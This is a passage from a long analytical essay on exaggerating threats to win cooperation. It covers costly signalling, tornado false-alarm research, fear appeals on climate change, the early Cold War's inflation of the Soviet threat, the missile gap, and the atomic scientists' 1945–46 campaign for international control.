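A speaker whose claims nobody can check may still be able to show belief in them through a costly signal, an act that someone who did not believe the warning would be unlikely to take. Suppose every speaker warns, so that a warning leaves listeners' belief that the danger is severe at 20 per cent. A speaker who knows the danger is severe would gain 8 from bringing about cooperation, and one who knows it is mild would gain 3. If speakers must first give up something worth 5 to get a hearing, only those who know the danger is severe will do so, and belief after such a warning rises to 100 per cent. Both kinds of speaker would give up something worth 2, so listeners would learn nothing from it, and neither kind would give up something worth 9.

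Brandt (2013) applies this reasoning to countries that cut their emissions alone before negotiations begin. If only the country itself knows how much climate change will hurt it, the cut credibly shows that it expects serious harm, even though it seems to be giving away its bargaining position. A country expecting little harm would find the cut too expensive.

A costly signal shows that the speaker believes the warning, but the warning may still be false, because sincere people who are badly mistaken also make sacrifices. The sacrifice must be real too. If the act brings the speaker donations, customers or votes, listeners should subtract those gains from what the speaker gave up.

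### What happens after real false alarms

Tornado warnings are useful for testing whether people discount warnings as the models predict, because forecasters issue them often and people soon find out whether a tornado came. In the United States, about three in four warnings are false alarms. In *False Alarms, Tornado Warnings, and Tornado Casualties* (2009), the economists Kevin Simmons and Daniel Sutter compared tornadoes from 1986 to 2004 and found that tornadoes killed and injured more people in areas where a larger share of past warnings had been false alarms. An increase of one standard deviation in that share raised expected deaths by 12 to 29 per cent and injuries by 14 to 32 per cent.

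This is strong evidence because it counts casualties rather than opinions. But it does not show what people did when they heard a warning, and places with many false alarms may differ in other ways. Surveys have given mixed results. Joseph Trainor and colleagues' *Tornadoes, Social Science, and the False Alarm Effect* (2015) found that people in counties with more false alarms were less likely to take protective action. JungKyu Rhys Lim and colleagues' *Cry Wolf Effect?* (2019), which surveyed 4,162 people in the south-eastern United States, found no such relationship. Surprisingly, people who thought false alarms were common were more likely to take shelter.

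Both surveys found that people's impressions of the false-alarm rate had little to do with the actual rate, and Lim's respondents thought warnings were more accurate than they were. This conflicts with the models above, which assume that listeners know how often speakers exaggerate. If real listeners don't know this, exaggeration may go unpunished for longer than the formula implies. Trust may also depend more on a few well-publicised failures than on the overall record.

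In an experiment reported in *The Cry Wolf Effect and Weather-Related Decision Making* (2015), the psychologists Jared LeClerc and Susan Joslyn asked people to decide, for a series of nights, whether to salt a town's roads against ice. Salting cost money, but failing to salt before a freeze brought a large penalty. An automated adviser recommended when to salt, and the researchers varied how often its advice was a false alarm. People made worse decisions when the false alarm rate was very high or very low. Lowering the rate slightly did not significantly change how often they followed the advice or how well they decided, but giving them the probability of freezing improved both.

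However, a warning can prove false without having been exaggerated, and sheltering for half an hour is a small inconvenience. Residents also have little reason to suspect the forecaster's motives. People who learn that a campaigner misled them may react more strongly, especially if credibility depends as much on perceived interests as the experiments cited by Colo and Pommey suggest.

### Frightening messages and costly action

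*Appealing to Fear* (2015), by Melanie Tannenbaum and colleagues, combined results from 127 papers, many of them on health, covering about 27,000 people. Frightening messages had a modest positive effect on attitudes, intentions and behaviour, and the effect was larger when the message also told people that they could do something about the danger.

The evidence on climate change is less encouraging. *Apocalypse Soon?* (Matthew Feinberg and Robb Willer, 2011) found that dire messages about warming made people more sceptical if they strongly believed the world is just. Messages that ended with possible solutions did not have this effect. The experiments were small, with fewer than 150 participants in total.

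In 2024, Madalina Vlasceanu, Kimberly Doell and colleagues published a much larger test, *Addressing Climate Change with Behavioral Science*. They tried 11 expert-proposed interventions on 59,440 people in 63 countries, according to a summary by the Hong Kong University of Science and Technology (HKUST, 2024). They measured belief in climate change, support for policies, willingness to share information and effort spent on planting trees. To get trees planted, participants had to work through pages of a tedious task.

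Provoking negative emotions did most to increase sharing, by about 12 per cent. Other interventions did most to increase belief and policy support, but by only 2 or 3 per cent. None of the 11 interventions increased tree planting, and several reduced it. Fear therefore helped spread the message, which takes almost no effort, but did not get participants to do more work. Cooperation between states depends on action that requires sacrifice, so the tree-planting result matters more here than the rise in sharing.

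None of these studies directly tests Hong and Zhao's model. They examined how individuals respond to frightening messages, which need not be exaggerated, rather than how governments decide whether to join a treaty. But the benefit of exaggeration in their model depends on greater alarm leading to greater sacrifice, an effect the 63-country study did not find.

### Exaggerating for a good end

In a 1989 interview with *Discover* magazine, the climate scientist Stephen Schneider said that scientists have a duty to tell the whole truth, with every doubt and qualification. But they also want to prevent a disaster, he said, and that requires public support and therefore media coverage, which they get by offering frightening scenarios and saying little about their doubts. Each scientist had to decide "what the right balance is between being effective and being honest". Schneider added, "I hope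 that means being both." Critics have often quoted the passage without that last sentence. Even with it, Schneider was describing a strong temptation to be selective, though not to invent anything.

Hong and Zhao met a similar reaction. *Townhall*, a conservative magazine, said academics had "proved" it was acceptable to lie about climate change, and the blogger Anthony Watts wrote that the paper openly advocated false claims. In another blog post, *Ignoble cause*, Sou (2014) pointed out that the abstract did not say this and was about the media and campaign groups, not climate scientists. That defence is only partly right, because Hong and Zhao do criticise scientists in the paper itself. *Exaggerating the Damage Caused by Climate Change*, a hostile commentary from Mises Wire, quotes a passage in which they accuse the IPCC of over-generalising its results and accentuating the negative.

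The agricultural economist Jayson Lusk makes a more careful objection in *Information manipulation a good idea?* He asks how anyone could know that an exaggeration will produce the right amount of action rather than draw money away from better uses. He also asks how the public will view the next campaign once it learns that the last one misled it. He notes research suggesting that campaign groups slant their messages to attract donations, so the people best placed to exaggerate for the common good may have other reasons to do it. He concludes that scientists who want lasting credibility should tell the truth as best they know it, "uncertainties and all".

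Hong and Zhao replied in an email, part of which appears in Lusk's *Information manipulation revisited*. They said that by a "rationale" for exaggeration they meant an explanation of why the media exaggerate, not a justification, and that they had found exaggeration could do harm through lost credibility. This is a fair reading of their results. But Lusk had some grounds for complaint, because he could quote them listing "information manipulation" as a novel mechanism for dealing with free riders, alongside taxes and quotas.

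Defending exaggeration by its consequences requires several things to be true at once. The speaker must know the real size of the danger and that an honest account would produce too little action. The audience must not find out, or must not care. Other speakers must not be exaggerating too, or listeners will already be close to disbelieving them all. The philosopher Sissela Bok, in *Lying* (1978), proposed that anyone tempted to deceive should ask whether they could justify it in public to reasonable people, including those they deceive. A policy of inflating threats does badly on this test, because announcing the policy would stop it from working.

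Schneider's dilemma may be less severe than it sounds, because it rests on the assumption that admitting doubt weakens a warning. In LeClerc and Joslyn's experiment, people deciding whether to salt a road followed the advice more often when they knew the odds. That decision is much simpler than whether to sign a treaty, but the result doesn't support the idea that audiences act only on certainty.

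Colo and Pommey find cases in which an expert who credibly tells countries the truth leaves them worse off, because uncertainty can make countries cautious. They expect scientists' professional ethics to favour informing people anyway. A scientist who follows those ethics will sometimes have to publish good news knowing that governments will do less as a result.

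## Naming a rival as the threat in the early Cold War

Like Schneider's climate scientists, American officials had to choose how much doubt to admit in public when they described the Soviet Union between 1947 and 1950. They wanted money from Congress and joint action from western Europe, and they got both. Their minutes, memoranda and memoirs have since been released, so historians can compare what they told the public with what they told each other.

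### Greece, Turkey and a speech to Congress

On 21 February 1947 the British embassy in Washington warned the State Department that Britain could not support the governments of Greece and Turkey after 31 March. Greece was fighting a Communist revolt, and the Soviet Union was pressuring Turkey over the straits that lead out of the Black Sea. The British thought Greece would need $250 million for the rest of the year, according to the Marshall Foundation's *The Truman Doctrine* (2014), a chapter from a biography of the new secretary of state, George Marshall.

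Officials agreed almost at once that the United States should take over, although they had conflicting reports about how bad the situation in Greece was. In October 1946 the Pentagon had judged the Greek army capable of putting down the revolt. Shortly before the British notes arrived, American envoys in Athens reported that collapse was imminent. The Foreign Office replied that its sources did not support this, though it agreed that the weak economy could eventually bring the government down. Dean Acheson, Marshall's deputy, put the envoys' warnings into a memorandum, left out the British view, and changed the title from "Critical Situation in Greece" to one that referred to imminent collapse. Acheson was applying the double standard that Kaufmann warns of, and he did so within the government, before anyone had addressed the public.

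In private, officials were worried but did not expect a war. According to the Truman Library's minutes, *Cabinet Meeting, March 7, 1947* (1947), Acheson told the cabinet that Greece was weeks from disintegration, that Turkey was much better off, and that military trouble was possible but doubtful. Truman called the request to Congress "the greatest selling job ever facing a President". When one cabinet member objected that the United States was pulling out of China while going into Greece, Truman answered that helping Chiang Kai-shek, whose Nationalists were fighting China's Communists, would be "pouring sand in a rat hole".

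The speech was much broader. On 12 March Truman told Congress that nearly every nation had to choose between two ways of life, one free and the other based on terror, and that the United States must support free peoples who resisted armed minorities or outside pressure. This promise became known as the Truman Doctrine. The State Department's draft had confined it to the Middle East. Loy Henderson, who ran the department's Near East office, recalled in a Truman Library interview that Acheson said Truman himself had extended it to the whole world.

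Several people who knew the facts thought the language went too far. George Kennan, the diplomat whose cables from Moscow had shaped the policy of containing Soviet power, thought the promise was too broad. George Elsey, a White House aide, wrote that Moscow had done nothing recently to justify an "all-out" speech. His superior, Clark Clifford, answered that the speech had to be the opening gun in a campaign to persuade people that the war wasn't over. Marshall, who was on his way to negotiate in Moscow, also protested. According to the Marshall Foundation, the White House replied that Congress would not act without a strong statement, and Marshall dropped his objection. About thirty years later, Clifford admitted that the rhetoric had perhaps been overheated.

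The Republicans who controlled Congress had come to Washington to cut spending, but they helped pass the bill. It gave $300 million to Greece and $100 million to Turkey, and passed by 67 votes to 23 in the Senate and 287 to 107 in the House. Arthur Vandenberg, the Republican chairman of the Senate Foreign Relations Committee, complained in a closed session that such a request was like a request for a declaration of war, because by the time it arrived Congress could do little except approve it.

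### Who wanted to scare the country

According to a famous story, Vandenberg told Truman that to get the money he should make a speech and "scare hell out of the country". He would have said it on 27 February, when Marshall and Acheson briefed congressional leaders at the White House. Vandenberg's files contain no diary entry for the meeting, only two copies of Marshall's statement. In the milder version in Acheson's memoir, published 22 years later, Vandenberg urged Truman to put the case to the public as Acheson had just put it to Congress. The blunt wording appears in *The Crucial Decade*, a popular history by Eric Goldman from the 1950s, and other writers have repeated it since. Literary Hub's *Between Existential Fear and Isolationist Exhaustion*, an extract from Clay Risen's 2025 book on the Red Scare, presents a version of it as fact. An article in The New York Review of Books attaches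 it to the Marshall Plan, which nobody had yet proposed. Vandenberg may have said something similar, but the quotation is too poorly sourced to rely on.

In any case, the State Department had the idea first. When an interviewer asked about Vandenberg's "alleged" remark, Henderson replied that "in general that was our idea from the very beginning", but that the department had called it telling people the truth about the situation. His staff had proposed a presidential speech on Communist expansion over the weekend after the British notes arrived, several days before Vandenberg heard about the crisis.

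Acheson's remark about making points "clearer than truth" is much better attested, because he published it himself in his memoir, *Present at the Creation* (1969). He was defending the 1950 campaign for rearmament, not the 1947 speech. Acheson guessed that the average citizen spent at most ten minutes a day on the world abroad, so he thought an official who wanted to reach that citizen had to speak simply and bluntly, leaving out qualifications and nuance. He thought most educators did the same. The comparison is weak because pupils can look up what a teacher left out, but the public couldn't read the most important document behind Acheson's campaign, which stayed secret until 1975.

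### The Marshall Plan and the Atlantic alliance

For a few months the public and private accounts nearly matched. In May 1947 Kennan's planning staff advised Marshall that western Europe's troubles came largely from the damage and exhaustion of the war, and that Communist activity was not the root cause. Marshall said much the same at Harvard on 5 June, when he offered American help against hunger and poverty rather than against any country, and left the offer open to the Soviet Union. The Europeans had to draw up a joint plan before they got any money, so the Marshall Plan gave them a reward for cooperating as well as a danger to fear. Sixteen governments drew up the plan. The Soviet foreign minister walked out of the preparatory talks in July, and Moscow made Poland and Czechoslovakia stay away.

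Congress still had to approve the money, and the case for it again relied on the Soviet threat. In February 1948 Communists took power in Prague. On 5 March General Lucius Clay, the American commander in Germany, cabled Washington that he now felt war might come "with dramatic suddenness". Clay later explained that the cable was meant to help the army in its budget hearings. History News Network's *Did Harry Truman Use Scare Tactics to Get the Marshall Plan Approved?* reports that the historian Frank Kofsky thought the administration had manufactured the scare, partly to rescue aircraft makers, and that Robert Ferrell disagreed. It also notes that intelligence analysts saw no immediate threat, yet the armed forces gained about $3 billion in funding, including a 57 per cent rise in funds for buying aircraft.

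The scare's effect on the Marshall Plan is harder to establish. Truman warned Congress of Soviet aggression on 17 March, three days after the Senate had passed the plan by 69 to 17, so his speech cannot explain that vote. The coup in Prague may well explain it. The House then passed the plan by 329 to 74, and Congress authorised $5.3 billion for the first year. Western Europe received about $13 billion over four years.

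In April 1949 twelve countries founded the North Atlantic Treaty Organization (NATO), promising to treat an attack on one as an attack on all. Officials presented the treaty as a guard against invasion, but Kennan had advised privately the previous November that Moscow still meant to win western Europe by political means, and that a pact would mainly reassure Europeans. Before the Senate voted, a senator asked Acheson, by then secretary of state, whether the United States would have to send substantial numbers of troops to Europe. Acheson answered with "a clear and absolute 'No'", and the Senate approved the treaty by 82 to 13. The House then voted to halve the money Truman had requested to arm the new allies. On 23 September Truman announced that the Soviet Union had tested an atomic bomb, and within days Congress agreed to about $1.3 billion, most of what he had asked for.

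### NSC-68, written to frighten the government

The Soviet bomb and the Communist victory in China led Truman to order a review of strategy in January 1950. Paul Nitze, who had succeeded Kennan as head of planning at the State Department, led the drafting of the resulting secret paper, NSC-68. Its first audience was Truman, who was trying to hold military spending to about $13 billion a year, and the officials helping him.

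The Council on Foreign Relations' *NSC 68 and the Dawn of the Cold War* quotes Acheson's explanation that NSC 68 was meant to "bludgeon the mass mind of 'top government'" so that the president could make a decision and have it carried out. Robert Lovett, another senior official, recommended "Hemingway sentences" and said that a country able to sell every useless article known to man should be able to sell its own very fine story.

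The National Security Council's *NSC 68* describes the Soviet Union as "animated by a new fanatic faith" and seeking absolute authority over the rest of the world. Its conclusions are calmer, repeating an older estimate that Soviet leaders probably did not intend to start a war with the United States at that time. They call for preparation because nobody could rule war out. Someone who read only the opening pages would have been far more alarmed than someone who studied the estimate. Nitze seems to have believed in the danger, however. According to *NSC-68*, a chapter in the biography *America's Cold Warrior*, he thought war considerably more likely in early 1950 than it had been the previous autumn.

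Air Force Magazine (2000) notes that the government had neither formally approved nor implemented NSC-68 when North Korea invaded the South in June 1950. Funding rose only after the invasion, when military appropriations for the fiscal year that began in July reached about $48 billion, more than three times the original plan. As with the Prague coup and the Soviet bomb, the event persuaded people whom officials' arguments had not. But officials had already taught Congress to see such events as parts of a single Soviet campaign. Otherwise, a war in Korea might not have led to rearmament in Europe.

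### Why alarm worked at home

The political scientist Theodore Lowi argued in the 1960s that the American constitution leads presidents to oversell both threats and the policies meant to meet them. Power is so widely shared among the president, Congress, committees and agencies that a new policy can fail at many points, and a crisis gets it through. The case for aid to Greece fits this well. Officials described a struggle over the fate of the free world and proposed $400 million in aid as the response.

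Thomas Christensen argues in *Useful Adversaries* (1996) that a government may see a long-term danger that justifies heavy spending now, while voters see only the taxes. Leaders can then win support for the spending by being tougher than they think wise in a more visible conflict. Christensen applies this to Truman's policy toward China. Truman thought aid to Chiang was wasted, but in 1948 he asked Congress to provide $570 million of it, because Chiang's friends in Congress could otherwise have held up the money for Europe. The administration had told the public that Communism must be resisted everywhere, so it found it hard to explain an exception for the world's most populous country.

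Benjamin Friedman argues in the Cato Institute chapter that when a policy gives large benefits to a few people and costs everyone else a little, the few will organise to support it and the rest won't bother to oppose it. Aid to Greece and Turkey, for example, cost less than three dollars per American. The benefits of military spending went to the armed services, contractors and the towns around bases and factories, all of which had reason to keep attention on the danger.

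This explanation suits the later Cold War better than its beginning. By early 1947 the armed forces had shrunk from 12 million people to under 2 million, and the defence lobby was weak. The costs in 1950 were neither small nor widely spread, since rearmament brought higher taxes and sent conscripts to Korea. Lowi and Christensen explain more about how the policy began. Friedman's own account allows for this. In it, leaders first exaggerate the threat to sell a policy, and the policy then creates organisations that keep exaggerating it to protect themselves.

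### The missile gap

In October 1957 the Soviet Union launched Sputnik, the first artificial satellite, on a rocket that could also carry a warhead to the United States. Nikita Khrushchev, the Soviet leader, boasted that his factories were turning out missiles like sausages. American politicians and journalists began to warn of a "missile gap" in intercontinental ballistic missiles (ICBMs). The table compares some figures for the Soviet force.

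| Source and date | Soviet ICBMs |
|---|---|
| Joseph Alsop, newspaper columnist, August 1958, forecast for 1961 | 1,000 |
| US national intelligence estimate, August 1958, possible by 1961 or 1962 | 500 |
| US Air Force intelligence, June 1961 | About 120 |
| National estimate, June 1961 | 50 to 100 |
| US Army and Navy intelligence, June 1961 | A few |
| National estimate, September 1961, with better satellite photographs | 10 to 25 |
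| Actual force in 1961, by most later accounts | About 4 |

Alsop expected the United States to have 70 missiles in 1961, which was close to the truth, but he overestimated the Soviet number by a factor of about 250. The United States actually had more missiles than the Soviet Union.

Much of this began as honest uncertainty. The estimate of 500 described what Soviet industry could build if Moscow made the effort, but politicians turned it into a forecast of what Moscow would build. Eisenhower doubted the gap, partly because U-2 spy planes had found so few launch sites. But the planes had covered only part of the country, and he would not reveal the secret flights to make his case. John F. Kennedy, who had taken up the missile gap in the Senate, used it in his 1960 presidential campaign. Voters could not check the claim, a common problem with claims about a rival's progress, including current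 ones about Chinese AI.

Friedman's theory would predict the disagreement among the services in June 1961. He argues that each service uses its own intelligence staff to promote the threats that justify its budget, and that an agency whose main job is to be accurate will do better but will still shift its estimates towards theirs. The Air Force, which would operate most of the new American missiles, gave the highest figure. The Army and Navy, which competed with it for money, gave the lowest and were nearly right. The national estimate lay between them. Rivalry among the services thus produced a nearly correct estimate, but that estimate prevailed only because of satellite photographs taken a few months later. By then President Kennedy had begun to expand the missile force, which eventually included 1,000 Minuteman missiles.

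### How much of the danger was real

The Soviet threat that Truman described in 1947 had a basis in fact. The Soviet Union had imposed obedient governments across eastern Europe, kept troops in Iran past the agreed date, and demanded a share in control of the Turkish straits. American Heritage's *We Can't Do Business with Stalin*, an article against the view that Truman started the Cold War, argues that Roosevelt had substantially lost confidence in Stalin's word before his death. Later events made the warnings look more justified. Stalin blockaded West Berlin in 1948, and Soviet archives have since shown that he approved the invasion of South Korea. Those who defend the rhetoric as proportionate can add that western Europe stayed free and that no general war came. Truman also seems to have been sincere. In a private letter of May 1947, *Harry Truman to Eleanor Roosevelt*, he wrote that the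 Greek and Turkish question had worried him more than anything in two years, and that he had grown surer he was right.

In *From the "Red Juggernaut" to Iraqi WMD*, Cavanaugh (2007) counts the early estimates of the Soviet threat as manipulation, because what the administration told Congress and the public differed markedly from what it knew privately. The documents support a narrower charge, that officials overstated Moscow's role in the Greek revolt and how likely one defeat was to lead to the next. They did not invent the claim that Greece was close to collapse, since they told each other the same thing they told Congress.

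Yugoslavia, Bulgaria and Albania helped the Greek rebels, as a United Nations commission found by nine votes to two in May 1947, but Stalin was much less committed. Past Daily's *Cold War and Dollar Diplomacy* says he deliberately gave the Greek Communists no support. In early 1948 he told Yugoslav visitors that the revolt should stop. American officials could not have known all of this in 1947, but they had little evidence for treating the revolt as a Soviet operation.

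The predicted chain of consequences was weaker still. Marshall had told the congressional leaders that Soviet domination might spread as far as India. Acheson, who thought Marshall had bungled the briefing, compared Greece to a rotten apple that would infect Iran, Africa, Italy and France. If, for illustration, the fall of Greece had an even chance of bringing down Turkey, Turkey's fall an even chance of bringing down Iran, and Iran's an even chance of opening the rest of the Middle East, the whole sequence would have a one-in-eight chance of happening. Marshall's wording was consistent with odds that low, but Acheson's comparison presented the spread as certain.

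### What the alarm cost

The first harm was that the United States took on commitments nobody had planned. In February 1947 Truman's advisers wanted money for two countries, but in 1951, despite Acheson's absolute "No", Truman sent four more divisions to Europe. Peace History's *Immaculate Deception*, a critical account, describes how members of Congress used the speech against Truman, asking why he was not doing more for Chiang, and how Republicans then accused him of "losing China". Christensen thinks the tougher policy towards China that followed helped to bring Chinese troops into the Korean War. Whether Truman's policy also led to the Vietnam War is disputed. Oxford University Press (2014) quotes the claim that the war grew "logically, even inevitably" out of his policy, and rejects it, arguing that the speech was not the decisive turn that later writers have described.

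At home, nine days after the speech, Truman ordered loyalty checks on federal employees, under rules that let the government use informants whom the accused could not confront. The speech did not cause the order, since Truman had appointed a commission on disloyalty the previous November, after the Republicans won Congress. But having described Communism as a worldwide conspiracy, he could not easily calm people who looked for it in Washington. In February 1950 Senator Joseph McCarthy began accusing the State Department of harbouring Communists, and Acheson became one of his main targets. *Truman Condemns M'Carthy Attacks as 'Hysteria' Spur*, a newspaper report, describes how Truman tried to undo some of the damage by asking veterans to lead a fight against "hysteria". Truman's opponents had taken over the alarm he raised, as Rosenberg warns can happen.

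The third harm was to diplomacy. Talks on international control of atomic energy, which treated the bomb itself as the danger, had already stalled. Marshall went to Moscow in March 1947 expecting some success over Germany, and the Marshall Foundation judges that Truman's message made the risk of failure incalculable. Marshall had told Acheson to go ahead with the message regardless. The conference broke up in April without a settlement, though the two sides were so far apart on reparations that it might have failed anyway. NSC-68 later advised against expecting much from negotiation until the West had rearmed. Marshall came to regret some of the language, and used to say that a country should not provoke and insult others unless it had the strength to back up its words.

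In Europe, as at Sherif's 1949 camp, a common enemy united one side but also deepened its conflict with the other. Countries that had fought each other in two world wars planned their recovery together and put their armies under one command. The Soviet Union responded to the Marshall Plan by tightening its control of the Communist parties through a new organisation, the Cominform, in September 1947, and by founding its own economic bloc in January 1949. When West Germany joined NATO in May 1955, it became the ally of countries that Germany had occupied eleven years earlier. Within days, the Soviet Union and seven other states, including East Germany, signed the Warsaw Pact.

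## Naming the atomic bomb as the threat in 1945 and 1946

Before American officials settled on the Soviet Union as the danger, some of the scientists who had built the atomic bomb tried to persuade people that the bomb was the danger. Because it threatened every country, they hoped it would lead rivals to sign an agreement that none would otherwise have accepted. The attempt lasted from June 1945 to December 1946.

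Fear of a rival had started the project. The physicist Joseph Rotblat worked on the British bomb and then at Los Alamos because he feared the Nazis might build an atomic bomb first (Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists, 2024). German scientists had made much less progress, but by the time the Americans learned this, their own bomb was nearly ready.

### The Franck Report

In June 1945, a month before the first test, seven scientists at the project's Chicago laboratory wrote a secret report for the War Department. The physicist James Franck chaired the group, and the chemist Eugene Rabinowitch drafted the report. *The Franck Report* (Franck, Hughes and colleagues, 1945) argued that secrecy could protect the United States for only a few years, because scientists everywhere knew the basic physics. A larger stock of bombs would not make the country safe either, because an enemy who feared being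 outgunned would be tempted to strike first, perhaps with bombs hidden in American cities beforehand. The remaining options were an international agreement or moving industry and people out of the big cities. The scientists admitted that such a move would be staggeringly difficult, and said they mentioned it to show what the country would face without an agreement.

The Franck Report saw hope for an international agreement because it expected every country to fear the bomb. It argued that even the Soviet Union, which had room to scatter its factories, would fear losing Moscow and Leningrad, so "only lack of mutual trust, and not lack of desire for agreement" could stand in the way. The report opposed dropping the bomb on Japan without warning because a country that had secretly built such a weapon and suddenly used it would struggle to convince others that it wanted to abolish it. It proposed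 first showing the bomb to representatives of the United Nations in a desert or on a barren island.

The government ignored the Franck Report of June 1945, although the Carnegie Endowment (2005) later judged that it had clearly predicted the problem of proliferation. The report was less accurate about the bomb's power. It called the bomb a million times more destructive than the German rocket bomb, and a military censor inked out "million" and wrote "thousand". A German V-2 rocket carried about a ton of explosive, and elsewhere the report described a bomb equal to 20,000 tons. By that figure the ratio was about 20,000, so the original claim was 50 times too high and the censor's was 20 times too low. The report was also too cautious about timing. It predicted 20,000-ton bombs in ten years, but the one that fell on Nagasaki two months later was about that powerful.

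### Frightening the public

After Hiroshima the scientists could speak openly. They formed groups at the project's sites and then a national federation. *A peril and a hope* (Smith, 1965), a history of the movement, sets out their three main points: the United States could not keep a monopoly on the bomb, there was no effective defence against it, and a nuclear arms race would probably destroy civilisation.

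The federation's first book, *One World or None*, published in 1946, cost a dollar and sold 100,000 copies, according to the Federation of American Scientists (2007). TIME's review, *World War III Preview*, called it a "calm, hair-raising warning". In May 1946 Albert Einstein became chairman of a new fund-raising body, the Emergency Committee of Atomic Scientists, which told the public that the only solution was international control of atomic energy and, ultimately, an end to war. The historian Paul Boyer, who was ten when the bomb fell on Hiroshima, later found that his father, a businessman with little interest in politics, had kept one of the committee's pamphlets and underlined parts of it.

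*Fallout* (Boyer, 1998) shows from the campaigners' letters and articles that they used fear deliberately. Harold Urey, a Nobel Prize-winning chemist, began a magazine article in January 1946, "I write this to frighten you." The office manager of the Chicago group advised a speaker to "scare them a little, and incidentally give them some scientific background". A radio programme described an attack after which troops closed Chicago permanently and nobody buried the dead. The Reader's Digest published a story in which a radioactive mist left 389,101 New Yorkers dead or missing. In 1947 one of its editors asked the physicist Robert Oppenheimer for help with a similar piece, telling him that it should be as sensational as possible within the limits of facts "which are true or which could be true".

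Most of these appeals ended by asking people to support international control, and the people who wrote them believed in both the danger and the remedy. Some of their colleagues still disliked the method. The Danish physicist Niels Bohr wanted more said about what countries could gain by cooperating. The critic Lewis Mumford warned in 1946 that the louder the campaigners shouted, the less the public would hear. David Lilienthal, who chaired the new Atomic Energy Commission, complained in 1947 of two years of horror stories and called fear "an unreliable ally". His job gave him a reason to object, since it included promoting peaceful uses of atomic energy.

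The government was giving the public a very different message from the scientists'. In September 1945 American officials dismissed reports of radiation sickness in Hiroshima as Japanese propaganda. In October Truman told Congress that atomic energy might prove more revolutionary than the wheel. By 1948, 61 per cent of college-educated Americans told Gallup pollsters that atomic energy would do more good than harm in the long run. Where the scientists exaggerated, they were therefore addressing a public that officials were reassuring with false statements.

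### How accurate the warnings were

The scientists' most important claim, that other countries would soon have the bomb, can be compared with what happened. Most of the forecasts in the table come from Gordin, in *How Long Until Armageddon?*

| Forecaster and date | Forecast | Year of the first Soviet bomb |
|---|---|---|
| Franck and colleagues, June 1945 | Three or four years to overcome the American lead | 1948 or 1949 |
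| Leo Szilard, physicist, October 1945 | Perhaps six years | 1951 |
| General Leslie Groves, head of the bomb project, November 1945 | Fifteen to twenty years, if the work was secret | 1960 to 1965 |
| Hans Bethe and Frederick Seitz, physicists, 1946 | Five years | 1951 |
| Central Intelligence Agency, September 1948 | Mid-1950 at the earliest, probably mid-1953 | 1950 to 1953 |
| Actual test | | August 1949 |

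Vannevar Bush, who had overseen wartime research, shared Groves's estimate that the Soviet Union would need about twenty years to build a bomb, according to *Winning and Losing the Nuclear Peace*. The scientists did not exaggerate how soon the Soviet bomb would come. Only the lower end of the Franck group's range was too early, by about a year, and the other scientists expected the bomb later than it came.

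The scientists were partly lucky, however, because they came closer than Groves despite knowing less. Groves knew the secret that his agents had secured 97 per cent of the world's known uranium, and the shortage did hold the Soviet project back. Gordin explains that Groves was right about the obstacles but did not allow for Stalin's ability to force a ruined economy to overcome them. The scientists were also vague about whether they meant a reactor, a test or a usable stockpile, and people went on saying "five years" in 1945, 1947 and 1949. Gordin sees the same vagueness in forecasts of AGI.

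The claim that there was no defence against the atomic bomb has held up well. Defenders could hope to shoot down some of the aircraft needed to carry the early bombs, but no country has since found a way to stop a large missile attack.

Other claims went beyond the evidence. The physicist William Higinbotham wrote in 1946 that in a future crisis people would know that they and their houses might vanish "in the next second". At the time only the United States had the bomb, and no missile could carry one across an ocean. According to TIME, the physicist Edward Condon wrote in *One World or None* that someone could keep the equivalent of 20,000 tons of TNT under the counter of a sweet shop, and that guarding against this would require a police state. But the Hiroshima bomb weighed more than four tonnes, far too much to keep under a shop counter.

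The book's title was the boldest claim of all. Many of the scientists believed that only some form of world government could control atomic energy, a view that the magazine Inkstick calls "nuclear one worldism". The title left out the outcome that followed, in which several states acquired nuclear weapons but fought no nuclear war with each other. Nobody in 1946 had grounds for treating disaster as the only alternative to a world authority, although eighty years without such a war do not prove that the risk was small.

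### From Acheson and Lilienthal to Baruch

The scientists did much to shape the proposal that reached the United Nations. In January 1946, with Soviet agreement, the General Assembly created a commission to work out how to control atomic energy. Dean Acheson led the committee that prepared the American position, and Lilienthal led its board of consultants, which included Oppenheimer.

The consultants decided that inspection alone would fail. If every country could run its own atomic plants and only had to promise not to make bombs, a large force of inspectors would have to work out what each plant was for. Good scientists would refuse a job that consisted of policing and auditing, and governments would resent the intrusion.

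The consultants proposed that an international Atomic Development Authority should own the uranium mines and run all the dangerous plants. An inspector who found a government operating a uranium mine would not have to ask why it wanted the uranium, because running the mine would itself be a violation. The consultants also wanted to spread the plants among several countries. If one government seized the plants on its territory, the others would know at once and would have plants of their own. The U.S. government published the plan in March 1946 as the Acheson-Lilienthal report.

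Truman then chose Bernard Baruch, a 75-year-old financier whom the Senate trusted, to present the American plan. On 14 June Baruch told the commission that it had to make "a choice between the quick and the dead", a passage that *Addressing Humanity's failure to establish Existential Security* (Lewis-Jones, 2025) uses as an epigraph. If they failed, he said, they would have condemned everyone to be "the slave of fear". The scientists' argument had become official American policy, but Baruch had added a demand that violators face certain punishment, which no country could use its Security Council veto to escape.

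Andrei Gromyko replied for the Soviet Union five days later. He proposed a treaty that would ban the production and use of atomic weapons and require countries to destroy their existing bombs within three months. Each country would then pass its own laws against violations. He wanted to keep the veto, and his draft treaty had no international inspectors.

### Inspection, the veto and who disarms first

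The Soviet Union was a closed country and relied partly on secrecy for its defence. Inspectors looking for uranium would have mapped its mines and industry, giving the American air force information it lacked. The United States had less to hide, since everyone knew it had the bomb. The Soviet government later accepted inspection in principle, but it never accepted the international ownership that the Acheson-Lilienthal plan depended on.

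The quarrel over the veto mattered less in practice. If the Soviet Union had broken the treaty and built bombs, only the threat of war could have stopped it, and other countries could have gone to war without a vote in the Security Council. Acheson thought talk of punishment added nothing to a treaty and would almost certainly lead the Soviet Union to reject it.

The order of disarmament mattered more, because each side's proposal required the other to take the first big risk.

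| | Baruch's order | Gromyko's order |
|---|---|---|
| First steps | The Soviet Union opens its mines and laboratories to the authority, and the United States keeps its bombs | The United States destroys its bombs, with nobody inspecting the Soviet Union |
| If the agreement then collapses | The United States has bombs and knows where the Soviet plants are | The United States has no bombs and does not know what the Soviet Union is building |

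Suppose a country gains 10 from a completed agreement but loses 20 if it moves first and the other side then cheats. It should move first only if it thinks the chance that the other side will comply is above two-thirds. If greater fear of the bomb raises the value of agreement from 10 to 40, that threshold falls to one-third. The scientists expected fear to work this way. But fear of the bomb also makes it worse to be cheated by a country that has one. If that loss rises from 20 to 80, the threshold returns to two-thirds.

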